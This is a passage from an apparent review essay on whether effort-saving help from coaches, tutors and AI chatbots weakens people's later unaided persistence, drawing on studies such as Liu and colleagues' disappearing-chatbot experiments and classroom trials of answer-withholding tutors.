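People can also value a result more because they worked for it. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) point out in *The Effort Paradox* that people avoid effort but also value what they get from it, and sometimes choose an activity, such as climbing a mountain, because it is hard. In the decision rule, this raises the value of the goal. If months of planning and running make fitness worth 12 to the woman instead of 10, a run is worth 7.2 before she counts the effort, just above the 7 she subtracts for it. If the coach did much of that work, the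 value of fitness may stay closer to 10.

A related idea is the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because they have already invested in it. Psychologists have shown it many times with money, but until recently the evidence for mental effort was poor. Cunha and Caldieraro reported that people who put more thought into choosing a product were more likely to stay with it when a slightly better one came along, but in 2010 Otto couldn't reproduce the result in a series of direct replications.

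Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, suspected that the type of choice mattered. A shopper who switches products still gets a product, but someone who abandons a half-finished project gets nothing for the work. They offered people a series of small projects, each of which might earn them a dollar and had a stated chance of success between 40% and 60%. Completing a project meant solving a hard arithmetic problem. Some projects then turned out to need a second problem, which people could solve or give up on. Among 36 participants in the laboratory, the odds that someone would take on a problem were about 4.5 times as high if they had already solved one for the same project. Among 89 participants online, the odds were about eight times as high.

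The amount of earlier effort mattered less than whether there had been any. A hard first problem made people more willing to continue than an easy one did, but only when the next problem was also hard. People had also spent more time on the projects they had already started, and Bogdanov and colleagues can't rule out that this time, or the confidence gained by solving a similar problem, explains some of the effect. Only people who accepted the first problem reached the second, so those choices came disproportionately from projects that people were keen on. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) note that effort affects the value of outcomes in different ways across studies, so it may not always increase it.

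The woman's goal is more like a project than a product, because if she quits in March, she loses much of what she gained from running in January. But this mechanism supports the critics less than it seems to. The coach doesn't run for her, so if it keeps her going for ten weeks, she will have invested thirty runs in the goal, compared with ten if she had quit after a few weeks on her own. (She may still not feel that a plan somebody else wrote is her own.) The critics' case is stronger when the help replaces the work, because a student whose chatbot solves every problem has invested almost nothing, however long she keeps at it.

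### Do people ease off when someone helps?

People may put in less effort even before help ends if they count on the helper. Fitzsimons and Finkel (2011), in *Outsourcing Self-Regulation*, argued that merely thinking about how another person helps with a goal makes people less motivated to work at it. Their first experiment had 52 participants, all women, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?*. Some wrote about how their partner helped with their health and fitness, and the rest wrote about help with their careers. The health group then planned to spend less time and effort on health and fitness in the coming week than the career group did. The difference was larger among women who had just done a mentally tiring task.

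In their second experiment, which measured behaviour, people who had thought about their partner's help with academic goals procrastinated longer than people in two control groups, leaving themselves less time for an academic task. In the third, people who reduced their effort after thinking about a helpful partner felt more committed to that partner than people who didn't.

A larger set of studies found the opposite. *For Better or for Worse?* (Briskin, Kopetz and colleagues, 2019), which Fitzsimons co-authored, reports three online studies with 850 participants in total. The first was a preregistered repeat of the 52-woman experiment, with 210 women. Those who wrote about their partner's help with health planned to put 0.47 standard deviations more time and effort into their health than those who wrote about help with their careers. The increase came almost entirely from the mentally tired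 women (0.87, against 0.10 for the others), the group in which Fitzsimons and Finkel had seen the largest drop. The second study, with 337 women, found an increase of 0.33 standard deviations, and being tired made no clear difference.

In the third study, 303 men and women wrote about either emotional support or something practical that their partner did for their fitness. The two groups' plans didn't differ. Women who wrote about practical help felt 0.46 standard deviations more committed to their health than women who wrote about emotional support, but the study had no group that hadn't thought about help with fitness.

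Briskin and colleagues have the stronger evidence on intentions. They calculate that the original effect size was f = 0.585, and researchers usually call anything above 0.4 large. Small experiments like the original often overestimate effects, because with so few people only a large difference reaches significance. But the newer studies have a weakness too, because the control group had just written about careers while the other group had written about health. Being reminded of health alone might make people rate it as more important and plan more exercise, whether or not anyone helps them.

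Both results could be right if people interpret help in different ways. Briskin and colleagues give the example of Jill, whose partner Jack cooks her healthy dinners. If Jill sees the dinners as *progress* towards better health, she may feel she has done enough for now and turn to another goal. If she sees them as a sign of *commitment*, or as making the goal more attainable, she has a reason to do more. The distinction between progress and commitment comes from Fishbach and Dhar's work on how people react to their own past actions. In the decision rule, seeing help as progress lowers the value of the next run relative to the alternatives, while seeing it as commitment raises the value of the goal or the chance of success.

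The data fit the commitment reading, at least for these women. In both of the first two studies, those who wrote about help with health also said their health mattered more to them, which statistically accounted for part of the increase in their plans. But they answered all the questions in one sitting, so it's hard to tell whether commitment caused the plans. The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone saw the help as progress, so they couldn't identify the people for whom help might backfire.

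Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people said they would do in the coming week, and many people don't follow through on plans to exercise. Data on actual behaviour could settle the dispute, but there is little of it. *Outsourcing Self-Regulation* (Briskin, 2016), the master's thesis that preceded the article, included a study in which 316 people could procrastinate on an entertaining task. The thesis abstract reports the reversal only for the two studies of intentions, and the later article leaves the procrastination study out. Briskin and colleagues do cite a 19-week exercise programme in which practical support, which is closer to what a coach does, increased physical activity.

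Easing off can also be sensible. Fitzsimons pointed out when the original studies appeared that the studies looked at only one goal, and that someone with a helpful partner can spread their energy across several. If the woman lets a coach plan her training and spends the time she saves with her children, she is putting less into fitness but may care about it just as much.

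## The case that it depends on which effort is removed

People don't seem worse off for never learning to fill out a financial-aid form because a tax preparer did it for them, but a student who has a chatbot solve all the fraction problems may do worse on the exam. Both kinds of help save effort, and people who hold the conditional view think much of the disagreement about persistence comes from treating them as the same.

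People who hold this view differ on how to decide which effort to remove. Education researchers mostly ask whether the effort builds something, and would remove it if it doesn't. Others care more about whether the person will ever have to manage without the help.

### Effort that teaches and effort that gets in the way

If a tutor explains too much, students get right answers without learning how, and if it explains too little, they get stuck and leave. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop tutoring software for mathematics, named this the *assistance dilemma*. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, they doubt that either side of the long debate over it in education will prove right. The best amount of help depends on what students are supposed to learn and how much they already know, so researchers have to find it separately for each kind of help.

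How well people do during practice is a poor guide to the best amount of effort. Robert Bjork coined the term *desirable difficulties* for obstacles that slow people down during practice but improve their later performance. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment in which students learned formulas for the volumes of solids. Some practised one solid at a time, while others practised with the solids mixed up. A week later, the students who had mixed practice solved 63% of new problems and the others solved 20%.

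Bjork and Bjork explain this by distinguishing how easily someone can recall a thing now from how firmly they know it. Practising what already comes to mind easily does little to strengthen that knowledge. When the problems are mixed, a student has half forgotten the cone formula by the time the next cone arrives, and the work of recalling it fixes it in memory. People often don't notice this benefit. In a study of painters' styles, most participants learned more from mixed examples but believed they had learned more from seeing one painter at a time. So a coach that removes whatever its users find least helpful could easily remove the effort that helps them learn.

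Much effort is worth removing, though. Bjork writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) that many difficulties, perhaps most, are undesirable, and that a difficulty helps only learners who are equipped to overcome it.

Sometimes the help itself adds effort that gets in students' way. Reddig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?*, randomly assigned 110 adult algebra students in Georgia to different versions of an optional online tutor. One version made students fill in every step of a problem, which could mean 10 to 20 boxes for a factoring problem. Another showed only a box for the answer and let students ask for steps. Students finished about 35% of the problems they started when every step was required, and about 65% when the steps were optional. Their course grades averaged 65% and 79% respectively, though the gap was nearer 10 points in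 the researchers' statistical model. Part of the difference in completion arises because a problem with one box takes less typing, but that can't explain the difference in grades.

An assistant can also do much of the work and still leave the useful part to the person. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, distinguish how much of the work a tutor does from how much the learner must decide before getting help. Their programming tutor may write an entire program, but first it asks the learner to make the decisions the program depends on, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. If the learner stalls, the tutor gives a hint, then a contrasting case, and finally makes that one decision itself. Once the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest hint.

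In their experiment, 131 adults tried this tutor, one that did whatever they asked, and one that only asked questions. The adaptive tutor required as much of people as the question-only tutor and frustrated them less. It gave away the full answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. The experiment examined how people worked with the tutors, not whether they would carry on alone. But a coach could borrow the idea by asking the woman which evenings she can keep free, then planning the whole week around her answer.

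Designers can also leave the help unchanged and try to change how people use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Between exercises, some people saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills. The feedback roughly halved their odds of requesting a full answer and raised their odds of solving a problem in a later test without AI by about 50%. Giving people points for using less help changed neither. This fits the idea that solving the problems is the effort worth keeping, although the feedback may also have made people try harder in the test.

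One experiment suggests that it can be hard to tell in advance which effort is useful. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had practised with web search or with personal feedback from human editors. Bjork and Bjork warn that looking up what you could have produced yourself wastes a chance to learn, which might have led us to expect the examples to do harm. Perhaps the participants didn't yet know what a good letter looked like, and so couldn't have produced one. That explanation is reasonable, but it is much easier to give after seeing the results.

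### Does it help to fade the help?

For effort that teaches something, the standard advice is scaffolding and fading. The term scaffolding comes from a 1976 article by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross about a tutor helping small children build a wooden pyramid. An experiment Wood published two years later gave teachers a simple rule to help more after a child fails and less after a child succeeds.

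Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated that experiment with 285 three-year-olds, up from 32 children in the original. Children whose tutors followed the rule did no better on their own afterwards than children whose tutors demonstrated, only talked, or mixed the two. The tutors were about as accurate as those in the original, so sloppy tutoring doesn't explain the failure to replicate. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says the result refutes only the belief that a simple step-by-step plan captures scaffolding, not scaffolding itself.

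Larger reviews also found no advantage for fading help. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017) pooled 144 experiments in science and mathematics teaching and found that software scaffolds improved learning by about 0.46 standard deviations. The benefit was about the same whether or not the support changed over time. The earlier *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* found larger benefits in studies without fading than in studies that faded help on a fixed schedule. These reviews compare separate studies that differ in many other ways, and they measure what students learned, which doesn't establish whether students will use it.

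So there is better support for choosing carefully which effort to remove than for any particular timetable for removing help.

### Three hard cases

To apply the distinction to persistence, we can ask whether the person will have to do each piece of work toward a goal herself once the help is gone, and whether doing it now will make it easier then. For joining a gym, the answer to both questions is no, so the coach may as well do it.

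Meal planning passes both tests at first. The woman will need dinner every night for the rest of her life, and planning teaches her which meals she can manage after a late shift. Once she has ten of those, planning another week is mostly repetition, and a coach could take it over with little loss. Unfortunately, this means planning is most useful in the early weeks, when she is worst at it and perhaps most likely to quit. Advocates of easier tasks would say that the lesson can't help her if she has already quit. As a compromise, the coach could plan five dinners a week while she plans two.

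Logging food by hand means estimating a portion and typing it in. Typing "80 g of pasta" into a phone teaches nothing, but judging that a plate holds 80 g is a skill the user could use for years without the app. A photo log removes both tasks. If the app asked the user to guess before it showed the figure, they would still practise estimating, and it would take only a few seconds. Bjork and Bjork report that attempting an answer can work better than rereading the material, even when nobody corrects the attempt.

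Getting to the gym is the hardest to classify. The bus ride builds nothing, and a gym next door would save her the trip for good. But she will have to leave the house alone when she would rather not, and on Eisenberger's theory this should become less unpleasant if something good regularly follows. The trip is therefore useful practice if she wants to become someone who goes without being pushed, but only a nuisance if her aim is fitness.

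A very large trial suggests that people can be nudged to persist without losing their own motivation. *Will They Try Again?* reports an experiment with 164,532 school students using an online tutor for maths and science. After a wrong answer, some saw a message encouraging them to try again, some saw the retry button highlighted in orange, and some saw both. Carnegie Mellon University's *Design Tweaks That Keep Students Learning* gives the increases in persistence as 2% for the message, 9% for the button and 11% for the two together. Both made it easier to choose to retry, but neither made the problem easier. Some of the effect carried over to problems where neither appeared, and a larger share carried over for the message. The students hadn't lost the help for good, so the trial only partly tests the effect of withdrawing it, but the result is some evidence against harm.

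The conditional view is weak in that it can explain any result. If unaided persistence falls, its supporters can say the assistant removed useful effort, and if it holds up, they can say the assistant removed useless effort. The view is useful only if they classify the effort before they see the results. The two tests above allow that, but the gym example shows that people could apply them honestly and still disagree.

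### Help that never has to end

On one version of the conditional view, unaided persistence matters only if the person is likely to lose the aid or wants to manage without it. For example, a short-sighted driver who stops driving whenever he loses his glasses is dependent on them under the strict definition, but few people would call this a failure of persistence or try to wean him off glasses.

Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that stairs, chairs and planes let people do things they couldn't do unaided, and that nobody expects people to outgrow them. He thinks support that never fades shouldn't count as scaffolding. He calls it *distributed intelligence*, meaning that the ability belongs to the person and the tools together. Scientists need computers to model the climate, for example, so it is pointless to ask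 whether they could do it without them. Where people can count on having a tool, Pea asks "Why fade?" and suggests that fading may be "a somewhat Puritanical concept".

He suggests deciding by weighing the risk of losing the support against the effort of learning to do without it. The driver is unlikely to be without spectacles for long, and no amount of effort would correct his eyesight. But the woman could lose her coach if her subscription lapsed, and she could learn to plan a week in perhaps a few Sundays. She might also want to learn for its own sake. Someone who took up running to prove that she could stick at something hasn't fully done so if she relies on the coach to keep her going.

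Researchers disagree about whether AI belongs in the same class as older tools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of how generative AI affected students' maths, argues that calculators and search engines took over narrow steps and left the reasoning to the student, whereas generative AI can take over the reasoning too. According to the study, this difference explains a loss of knowledge that the older tools didn't cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats the question as open, and cites research that links everyday use of technology with a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. But that link could arise because people whose memory is failing stop using their devices.

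The objection matters more for the student than for the runner, because the runner's coach can't run for her. The comparison with a calculator holds up fairly well for the runner. The spectacles comparison has a different flaw, because spectacles don't weaken the eyes and the critics' whole complaint is that help weakens people. Even so, an aid that does some damage can be worth having if it does enough good first.

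### A break-even sum

Suppose the woman wants to exercise every day. She manages it on 50% of days without a coach, 80% with one, and only 40% after losing the coach. With these invented figures, the critics are right about the harm.

Each day with the coach adds 0.3 active days. Each day afterwards costs her 0.1, compared with never having had it. Over the whole period her gain is

0.3 × days with the coach − 0.1 × days after it.

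The net effect on her active days is negative only if the time after the coach is more than three times as long as the time with it. Ninety days with the coach put her 27 active days ahead, and the shortfall afterward takes 270 days to cancel that lead.

The answer changes a great deal with what happens to the 40%:

| How often she exercises after the coach ends | Cost compared with never having had it | When 90 days of help become a net loss |
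|---|---|---|
| 40% of days, permanently | 0.1 active days per day, without end | After 270 days |
| 40%, rising steadily to 50% over 180 days | 9 active days in total | Never |
| 40%, rising steadily to 50% over 720 days | 36 active days in total | After 360 days |
| Never, because she gives up | 0.5 active days per day | After 54 days |
| 60% of days, because she has formed a habit | None; she gains 0.1 active days per day | Never |

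If she recovers at a steady rate, the help is a net loss only if recovery takes more than six times as long as the help lasted. If the damage is permanent, her losses eventually exceed her gain. For example, after one year with the coach and ten without, she has gained about 110 active days and lost 365.

A group average can hide the worst outcome in the table. If a group exercises on 40% of days after losing a coach, everyone may have slipped a little, or one person in five may have quit while the other four are back at 50%. For the person who quit, the help was no longer a net benefit after less than two months.

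The calculation assumes that the woman would have stayed at 50% without help. Many people drift away from exercise, so if she would have dropped to 30% by next year, 40% after the coach is an improvement. The calculation also counts every day equally, which is roughly right for exercise but wrong for exams. A student who practises with a chatbot for a year and then sits one paper alone cares almost entirely about the day without help.

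### Where the three positions part

The people who hold these positions could agree on the sum and still put different numbers into it. They disagree about the answers to these questions:

1. Does willingness to try fall when the help ends? Critics expect it to, and advocates of easier tasks don't. Liu and colleagues suspect that instant answers teach people to expect them. On the conditional view, the drop should appear when the assistant did the part that people learn from, and not when it did the chores.

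2. Does it matter who wrote the goal? An assistant may well write a clearer goal than the woman would, and a clear goal is easier to act on. But she may care less about a goal she didn't work out for herself. Supporters of the conditional view would want to know whether writing it was a chore for her or the point at which she decided what she wanted.

3. Does habit take over? More runs with a coach mean more chances for running to become automatic, which would make the end of the help harmless. The risk is that the coach's message becomes the trigger, in which case the habit goes when the message does. Seven o'clock on a Tuesday will still come round after she cancels.

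4. Is saved effort restorative? If planning tires people out, a coach that plans leaves the woman fresher for the run, and this is a benefit that the effort cost of the run itself doesn't capture. If planning was never tiring, or she spends the saved half-hour answering work emails, there may be nothing to restore.

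## What happens to effort when an AI assistant is taken away

Critics of effort-saving help expect people to become less willing to try once the help ends. Liu and colleagues tested this three times by giving people a chatbot and then taking it away. Other teams have had people work alone after using AI, but they asked people how they felt or scored their tests. Those results are less direct evidence about persistence, because someone can be bored and carry on, or fail a test after attempting every question.

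### Three experiments with a disappearing chatbot

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people across the three experiments. In each experiment, one group had a chatbot until the last three problems, and the other group never had one. The chatbot received each problem automatically and gave complete answers on request, so a participant could get a solution without reading the question. Participants were told that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. The table shows how many of the last three problems people skipped.

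| Experiment | People recruited | Task | What the control group lost before the test | Skipped after losing the chatbot | Skipped by the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | 12 fraction problems, then 3 alone | Nothing | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 667 | 11 fraction problems, then 3 alone | A panel of worked examples | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 201 | 5 reading questions, then 3 alone | A panel of reading tips | 8% | 1% |

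In the second experiment, only the drop in correct answers was clear. Liu and colleagues also looked separately at people who had solved all three warm-up problems before the chatbot appeared. Among them, those who then had the chatbot solved 78% of the test problems, compared with 85% in the control group. They skipped 7%, compared with 5% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

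The third experiment tested whether the effect extended beyond arithmetic. Each question gave people two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and asked how the second author would respond to the first. After losing access to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, people answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% in the control group. The gaps in correct answers and in skipping were each 0.42 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small to medium. With only 168 people left in the analysis, the true gaps could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations.

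Losing the chatbot seems to have made a minority of people give up while most carried on as before. The 85 people who lost it faced 255 questions in total, so the 8% skip rate in the table is about 20 skips, and at least three-quarters of these people skipped none. A "skip" here includes any answer given in under five seconds, which is too little time to read the texts. When Liu and colleagues left out the two people with the lowest scores, the rate fell to 6%, still clearly above the control group's 1%.

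### Would they have skipped anyway?

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the chatbot group, which could account for the whole gap between the groups. If each group began with 177 people, 171 remained in the chatbot group and 134 in the control group, and they skipped 20% and 11% of the test problems, respectively. If the 49 excluded people had been kept and had skipped about half the problems, both groups would have skipped about 21%. That assumption is plausible because most of the excluded people had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. The later experiments avoided this bias by using warm-up problems.

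Another worry is that Liu and colleagues told participants their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right. The reading experiment paid $3.40 for about 13 minutes, so someone who skipped questions and finished in ten earned about $20 an hour. Both groups had this incentive to skip, so it can't explain the difference between them. But participants had little reason to persist except interest or conscientiousness, and many were probably close to giving up from the start. For someone in that position, a small change in how hard the work feels is enough to make them quit. The same session might have no effect on a student with an exam to pass.

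People may also have skipped because losing the chatbot annoyed them, and that annoyance would fade within the hour. The control groups in the later experiments also lost a panel, but in the fraction experiment it held solutions that everyone had already seen, and in the reading experiment it offered tips such as reading the question first. Removing those panels controls for a sudden change on the screen, but hardly for the annoyance of losing a chatbot that answers everything.

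Liu and colleagues also gave the two groups different instructions in the second experiment. They encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and told the AI group to use the chatbot however they liked. People in the control group may already have had written work in front of them when the test began. People who knew they were in the "AI-assisted learning condition" could reasonably have thought the researchers were interested in the part with the AI and that the three problems without it were an afterthought.

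The most important explanation is lack of practice, which makes it more sensible to skip questions. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also one of the practice problems. People in the control group had worked on it alone a few minutes earlier, whereas people with the chatbot could have copied the answer without following the steps. Lack of practice explains the reading experiment less well, since five questions can't make anyone a much better reader. People may still have learned to handle the format, because all eight questions paired two texts in the same way. Of the three experiments, the reading one is the hardest to explain without some loss of willingness to try.

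Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes, so they don't know whether daily use would make the effect grow or shrink. They suspect it would grow, because each use of the chatbot makes unaided work feel harder and the next use more tempting. But feelings about AI can also fade quickly. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang report in *When AI Does the Work* (2026) that Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that professionals who had ChatGPT for writing tasks were more satisfied with their jobs, but the difference had disappeared after two weeks.

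### Asking for answers and asking for hints

People in the second experiment could use the chatbot as they liked. Those who asked it directly for answers did worse on the test than every other group, and worse than they had in the warm-up. Liu and colleagues found the results for people who asked for hints encouraging enough to think it worth testing a tutor that asks questions instead of answering them.

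This is what the conditional view predicts, since someone who asks for a hint still does the work they learn from. But people chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers. Those who wanted answers may have been in a hurry, weak at fractions or bored, and any of these would also make a person skip problems later. Comparing people with their own warm-up scores helps a little, because it accounts for how good they were at the start, but it doesn't account for the test being harder. Each warm-up problem needed one operation, such as 2/3 × 1/2, while one of the test problems was (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4). Someone with a shaky grasp of fractions could solve the first and not know how to do the second, with or without a chatbot.

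In a study of programming classes by Lehmann and colleagues, students who used a language model to get explanations tended to learn more, while those who used it to get solutions didn't. This study has the same limitation, because the students chose how to use the model. Maier and colleagues came closer to a fair test by randomly choosing who saw the feedback that discouraged people from requesting full answers.

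To settle how AI help affects persistence, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that gives answers and others to one that gives only hints, then remove both and count who stops trying. Two trials in schools randomly assigned students to a tutor that withholds answers, but they measured test scores rather than persistence.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Some had unrestricted access to GPT-4, some had a version with guardrails that guided them without giving the answer away, and some had no AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that students with unrestricted access did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI. Students with the guarded version also did better during practice. The guardrails mostly prevented the harm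 in the exam, but these students did no better there than the control group.

A lower exam score is not evidence that students gave up, because a student who copied answers all term might try every question and get most of them wrong. The exam result fits the drop in correct answers that Liu and colleagues found, which is the more robust of their two findings. It neither supports nor weakens their other finding, the drop in persistence.

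Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest in the guarded tutor once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers, which could be one reason it brought no gain. If an assistant leaves the useful effort to users, they may close it. In their own trial, the researchers tried to get around this by giving students a reason to want the help. More than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent a class period in March 2026 on NUMI, a platform that combines videos with practice problems.

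Half the students, chosen at random, had an AI tutor within NUMI. When a student asked for help getting started, the tutor offered two first steps, one based on a common mistake, and the student had to choose between them. After a wrong answer, it led the student through the problem in stages. The other half had no AI and saw a complete worked solution after each mistake. Separately, the researchers required a random half of all students to get three problems in a row right before moving on, while the rest could move on more freely. They reasoned that a student who has to solve the next problem alone gains little from being told the answer to the current one.

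Without the AI tutor, students who had to get three problems in a row right before moving on completed 4.6 more problems in the first exercise than students who were free to move on, and were 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right. A week later, they did no better on a test without help. Making people persist doesn't guarantee that they benefit, and some of the students may have reached three in a row by guessing.

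The AI tutor slowed students down. Those who were free to move on completed about one fewer problem in the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on it. Students with the tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On the test a week later, the tutor made almost no difference for students who had been free to move on. Among students who had to get three problems in a row right, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched the first exercise. That difference is borderline statistically significant, but it is about as large as the whole benefit of practising the topic.

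The week's delay makes this a more demanding withdrawal test than the one Liu and colleagues ran, and there was no sign that the tutor left students worse off. But the results don't show who gave up, because Oreopoulos and colleagues marked blank answers as wrong. Separating blanks from mistakes would give them something close to a measure of unaided persistence for thousands of children. The comparison group also had help, in the form of worked solutions, so the trial compares two kinds of help and can't show how either compares with practising alone.

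*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. It relies on differences in how easily students can hand a problem to a chatbot and in whether teachers supervise the work, not on an experiment. Students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. They could have spent less time because they quit sooner when a problem got hard, or because they pasted in an answer and moved on. Only the first would be a loss of persistence.

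### How it feels to work alone again

Two sets of experiments with office tasks examined what people think of unaided work after using AI. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues (2026) recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. The participants first did a writing task like those in their own jobs. One group wrote unaided, and another copied and pasted what an AI produced. A third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI.

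After the first task, people who copied and pasted from AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote unaided. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work without AI, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. After they then wrote something alone, they were 21% less satisfied than people who had never used AI, and their confidence and sense of meaning were still lower. People who drafted first and then used AI felt about the same as people who worked unaided.

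Yin concludes that passive use makes employees reluctant to do the task by hand. The experiment didn't quite test this, because everybody had to write the second text. People may also have been right to feel less satisfied, if their own writing was worse than the AI's.

We can guess how much these changes would matter to persistence. Suppose a 10% drop in confidence lowers someone's estimate of their chance of success by a tenth. For the woman with the running coach, the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.54, so running is worth 5.4 to her instead of 6 before she counts the effort. She changes her mind only if the effort of a run is between 5.4 and 6. For most people, the effort wouldn't fall in that range on a given evening, which is consistent with the small number of people who gave up in the reading experiment. But for someone who decides three times a week for a year, it would sooner or later.

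Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people, which they describe for managers in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People wrote Facebook posts, emails and performance reviews or brainstormed ideas. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both tasks alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). When people who had used ChatGPT moved to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked alone throughout.

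Wu and colleagues expected people's sense of control to matter, and it did fall while they were using AI. But it recovered as soon as they worked alone, and their motivation fell anyway, so a loss of control can't fully explain the drop in motivation. The researchers put more weight on contrast, suggesting that the second task seemed dull after AI had taken over the most demanding and interesting parts of the first. This would fit the idea that people compare their current work with what they have just got used to.

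The second task was also a different kind of work from the first. This is some evidence against the idea, which Eisenberger's theory of learned effort partly implies, that the damage stays within the activity the AI helped with. If the effect carries over in ordinary life, a coach that makes meal planning effortless could make the woman's other chores feel more tedious too. However, nobody in these experiments could quit the dull task, and a bored person with a deadline usually finishes. Boredom may matter more over a longer period, since Woolley and colleagues found in their work on resolutions that people who enjoyed a pursuit more were more likely to stick to it.

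Lee and colleagues found that collaborating with AI did no harm, which seems inconsistent with the results of Wu and colleagues, who also describe their participants as collaborating with AI. The difference may be who wrote the first draft. Lee and colleagues had people write before they could use the AI, while in the performance reviews that Wu and colleagues describe, the AI wrote much of the content. This would support the view that the result depends on which effort the assistant removes, but it rests on a comparison of two projects that used different questionnaires.

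### When AI could do the job

Outside an experiment, the chatbot usually stays available. A student who decides to write a program without AI still has AI on her phone, and the decision rule describes how this could weaken her effort even if she never uses it. Suppose a good grade is worth 10 to her, and she has a 0.9 chance of getting it either way. Writing the program herself takes effort that she counts as 5, so it is worth 9 − 5 = 4. Getting a chatbot to write it takes effort that she counts as 1, so it is worth 8, and this is now her best alternative. The work is no harder and she is no less skilled, but writing the program herself is no longer worth it by comparison. If having learned to program is worth a further 5 to her, writing it herself is worth 9 and she does the work.

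For the woman with the coach, this applies to her meal plans and her training diary, but not to the running itself.

For *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of a compulsory introductory programming course. Six said knowing what AI could do made their own effort feel less worthwhile. One who found coding exciting called it "kind of demoralizing" to spend so long on something AI could do in about three seconds. Others compared themselves with classmates, including the student whose question gives the paper its title. She was annoyed that people who used AI could get higher grades for less work, and was using it more herself as a result. Another said she would probably fail the course without AI, but she also thought she would learn more without it.

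The interviews can't show how common any of this is, or that AI caused it. Tran and colleagues first showed each student a one-minute video of AI writing code, then asked how AI had affected their enjoyment, their confidence and so on. Some students might not have mentioned these effects otherwise. But five students said AI made the work less frustrating by getting them past errors, and one of them said this let him go back to working the problem out himself. His account illustrates the argument for making tasks easier, because a beginner who has been stuck on one line for an hour may well give up.

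Nikolova and colleagues tested a related idea by asking 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a randomly chosen half read that AI software had written them, and the other half read that a marketing professional had. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own, and about 26% did. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%.

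The effect came mainly from the Netherlands, where it was about 4.5 points. In the American sample it was less than one point and could easily be due to chance, though the difference between the countries is too small to show that the label works differently in them. People also found the task slightly less meaningful, by about 0.05 standard deviations, when they thought an AI had written the slogans. The researchers warn in their summary for Brookings that participants judged output labeled as AI and never worked with an AI. Offering a slogan is also a single voluntary act, which is different from persisting when a task gets difficult.

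An experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) found the opposite. They gave 654 Americans the same short story and told some of them that ChatGPT had written it. Participants could then choose to copy out text for a minute in order to read the ending, and those who thought the story was by ChatGPT copied about 19% more words. Nikolova and colleagues point out that only people who chose to continue did the copying, so the two groups may already have differed. Together, the experiments give little reason to think that an AI label has a large or consistent effect on effort.

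People may also hand work over to AI because they misjudge how much effort it would take. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 8. On the easiest tasks, it made them ten seconds slower, because typing or pasting the question took longer than answering it. People also overestimated the mental effort of doing the tasks alone. They predicted 2.66 on a seven-point scale, while people who did the tasks alone rated them 2.36.

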